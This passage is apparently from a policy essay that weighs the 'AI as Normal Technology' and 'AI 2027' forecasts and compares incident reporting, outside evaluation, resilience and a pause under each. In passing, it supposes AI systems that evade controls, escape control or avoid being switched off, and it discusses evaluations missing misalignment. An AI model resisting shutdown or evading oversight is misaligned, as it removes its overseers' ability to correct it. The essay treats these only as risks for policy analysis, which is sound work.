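One of the best-known models comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects to take decades. People and institutions would have time to shape those effects, because benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be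 a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their model and the one in *AI 2027*, the scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. The two models rest on different accounts of cause and effect, so mixing their assumptions may produce an inconsistent "hodgepodge". Narayanan and Kapoor add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale, not slightly.

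This is a good argument against inventing a compromise model, but not against a linear pool, which gives each complete model some probability without mixing their assumptions. People also don't have to accept a model whole. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, so someone can coherently accept only one set. The journalist Derek Thompson does roughly that. He agrees that AI's effect on jobs has so far looked normal, but thinks its dangers may justify extraordinary government action.

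In a 2025 RAND paper, Robert Lempert argued more generally for keeping several models. Experts usually advise governments by making predictions, but under deep uncertainty this can undermine trust and hinder good decisions, since both experts and decision makers are sure to be surprised. Lempert recommends that experts present several models and work with officials and the public to find robust policies, which they revise as they learn. The paper is about the transformation of society and the environment in general and doesn't test any AI policy.

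A full RDM study of AI policy is hard to find. RAND's *Expert Insights* lists water, energy and coastal resilience as areas where the organisation uses the method. The pilot study of capabilities for AI crises applied several decision rules to ratings rather than simulated futures. An earlier project partly combined the two approaches. In a 2023 workshop described in Metaculus' *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts*, subject experts and professional forecasters assigned probabilities to a range of scenarios to find the policies that would most reduce the risk from misaligned AI.

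### What opposing authors agree on

Authors from both sides have also looked for common ground. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is a joint statement that grew out of a two-day workshop, where participants tried to find strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised when they could not. The co-authors support independent audits of AI systems during and after training, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

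Opposing camps can make the same mistake. All the authors expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, that forecast proved wrong within ten months, when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem.

The two sides also agree on some policies for different reasons. One way to check whether such agreement is spurious is to ask if each side would still want the policy after accepting the other's model. In the earlier example of merging a country's AI companies, neither person would. The rule on critical systems passes this test for now, because both sides think nobody can yet guarantee how an AI system will behave. But the *AI 2027* team thinks handing over important decisions may make sense once someone has rigorously shown that a system is safe, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control. Convincing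 evidence of alignment could therefore end the agreement.

### Four policies under both models

The table below uses the rapid progress expected in *AI 2027* to represent the concerned camp, and Narayanan and Kapoor's model to represent the sceptics. Where a source doesn't discuss a policy directly, the entry is an inference from its model.

| Policy | What the concerned camp would expect | What the sceptics would expect |
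|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Early warning of dangerous behaviour, at little cost | Better evidence about actual harms, at little cost |
| Outside evaluation | Some dangerous systems found in time, with a risk of false reassurance | Time for defenders to prepare, at little cost unless it leads to licensing |
| Societal resilience | Less harm from misuse but little protection from superintelligence, at moderate cost | The main defence against catastrophe, at considerable public expense |
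| Pause on frontier development | Time to work on alignment, at the cost of delayed benefits | A few months' delay at a high cost in freedom and lost benefits, and possibly more risk |

The camps' agreement on incident reporting looks real. Someone who switched from one camp's model to the other's would still want to know when AI systems cause damage or evade controls, and the joint statement supports prompt disclosure of safety incidents whether or not AI begins to improve itself rapidly. The camps would probably disagree about what the reports meant. If a system had avoided being switched off, one camp might see a warning of takeover, while the other might see a fault for engineers to fix.

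Outside evaluation would also have support under either model, but the two sides would use the results differently. They agree that tests will often miss misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this because they rely on other ways of controlling AI, while *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail as systems become superhuman. The two sides can therefore agree that auditors should examine a system, but not necessarily that a company should be free to release it if it passes.

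They may also disagree about how far the government's powers should go. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) regard voluntary evaluations before release as a fairly modest step that could give defenders time to prepare. They are much more worried about licensing, which would give governments continuing authority over which models companies can release.

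Resilience is the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Kapoor and Narayanan's examples include rewards for people who report software flaws, AI-assisted security tests for hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central, partly because they expect highly capable AI models to remain widely available.

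Others support resilience for reasons that don't depend on either camp's estimate of extinction risk. RAND analysts see resilience as an advantage in national competition, because a country keeps only those benefits of AI that accidents and misuse don't destroy. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

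A worked example shows why the camps can agree on resilience without agreeing on how much it achieves. Suppose it halves the risk from misuse but does nothing about AI systems that escape control. All the figures except the two totals are invented:

| | Risk from misuse | Risk from loss of control | Total risk | Total with resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned camp | 4% | 16% | 20% | 18% |
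| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.07% |

The sceptics expect resilience to remove about two-fifths of the risk they estimate, so they might reasonably treat it as the main defence. The concerned camp expects it to remove only a tenth of a much larger risk. That is still a reduction of two percentage points, 40 times what the sceptics expect, so the concerned camp has more reason to fund it. The two camps' reasons are compatible, and their agreement holds as long as nobody offers resilience as a substitute for stronger measures.

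The two camps disagree about whether a pause would help at all. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on leading AI development and collected over 25,000 signatures within five weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the core techniques are well known and that freely available models are only months behind the best. They argue that governments would need increasingly intrusive controls to prevent others from catching up, and that a single discovery that made AI cheaper to train could defeat those controls. If society had relied on them instead of preparing, the damage would then be greater. The concerned camp could accept all this and still want a pause if it thought the extra months might be enough to make progress on alignment.

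Support for slowing AI can also hide disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish critics who want to slow improvements in AI because they fear superintelligence from people who want to limit its adoption to protect existing professions and institutions. Both groups might vote to begin a pause, but the first might want alignment solved before ending it, while the second might want new protection for workers.

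### Are the agreed policies enough?

If the concerned camp is right, the policies that both camps accept may be far too weak. In the worked example, resilience leaves an 18% chance of catastrophe. Even if reporting and evaluation removed a quarter of that, 13.5% would remain. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project (the team behind *AI 2027*), disputes the claim that people can control advanced AI without solving alignment. It also rejects the idea that governments should give low priority to risks because they are speculative or not yet immediate.

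Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even the easy policies will be very hard to put into practice, and that if governments can't manage those, there is little hope for radical ones. The record so far supports their first point. As of May 2026, they had yet to see concrete action from the US federal government on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, although both camps wanted all three. They blame accumulated veto points and procedures that slow ordinary policymaking. If they are right, a better risk estimate wouldn't remove the main obstacle.

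Starting with the agreed policies makes sense if there will be time to add stronger ones. Governments could improve their chances of acting in time by preparing a restriction now and agreeing in advance on what would trigger it. One possible trigger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this, so both camps would treat it as important evidence.

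Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. A later success could serve as the alarm in a policy of monitoring and preparedness. But *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, so under its model an alarm that waited for full automation would probably come too late. An alarm useful to both camps would have to rely on an earlier sign, such as AI completing a set share of a company's research unaided, and the sceptics would have to accept some false alarms.
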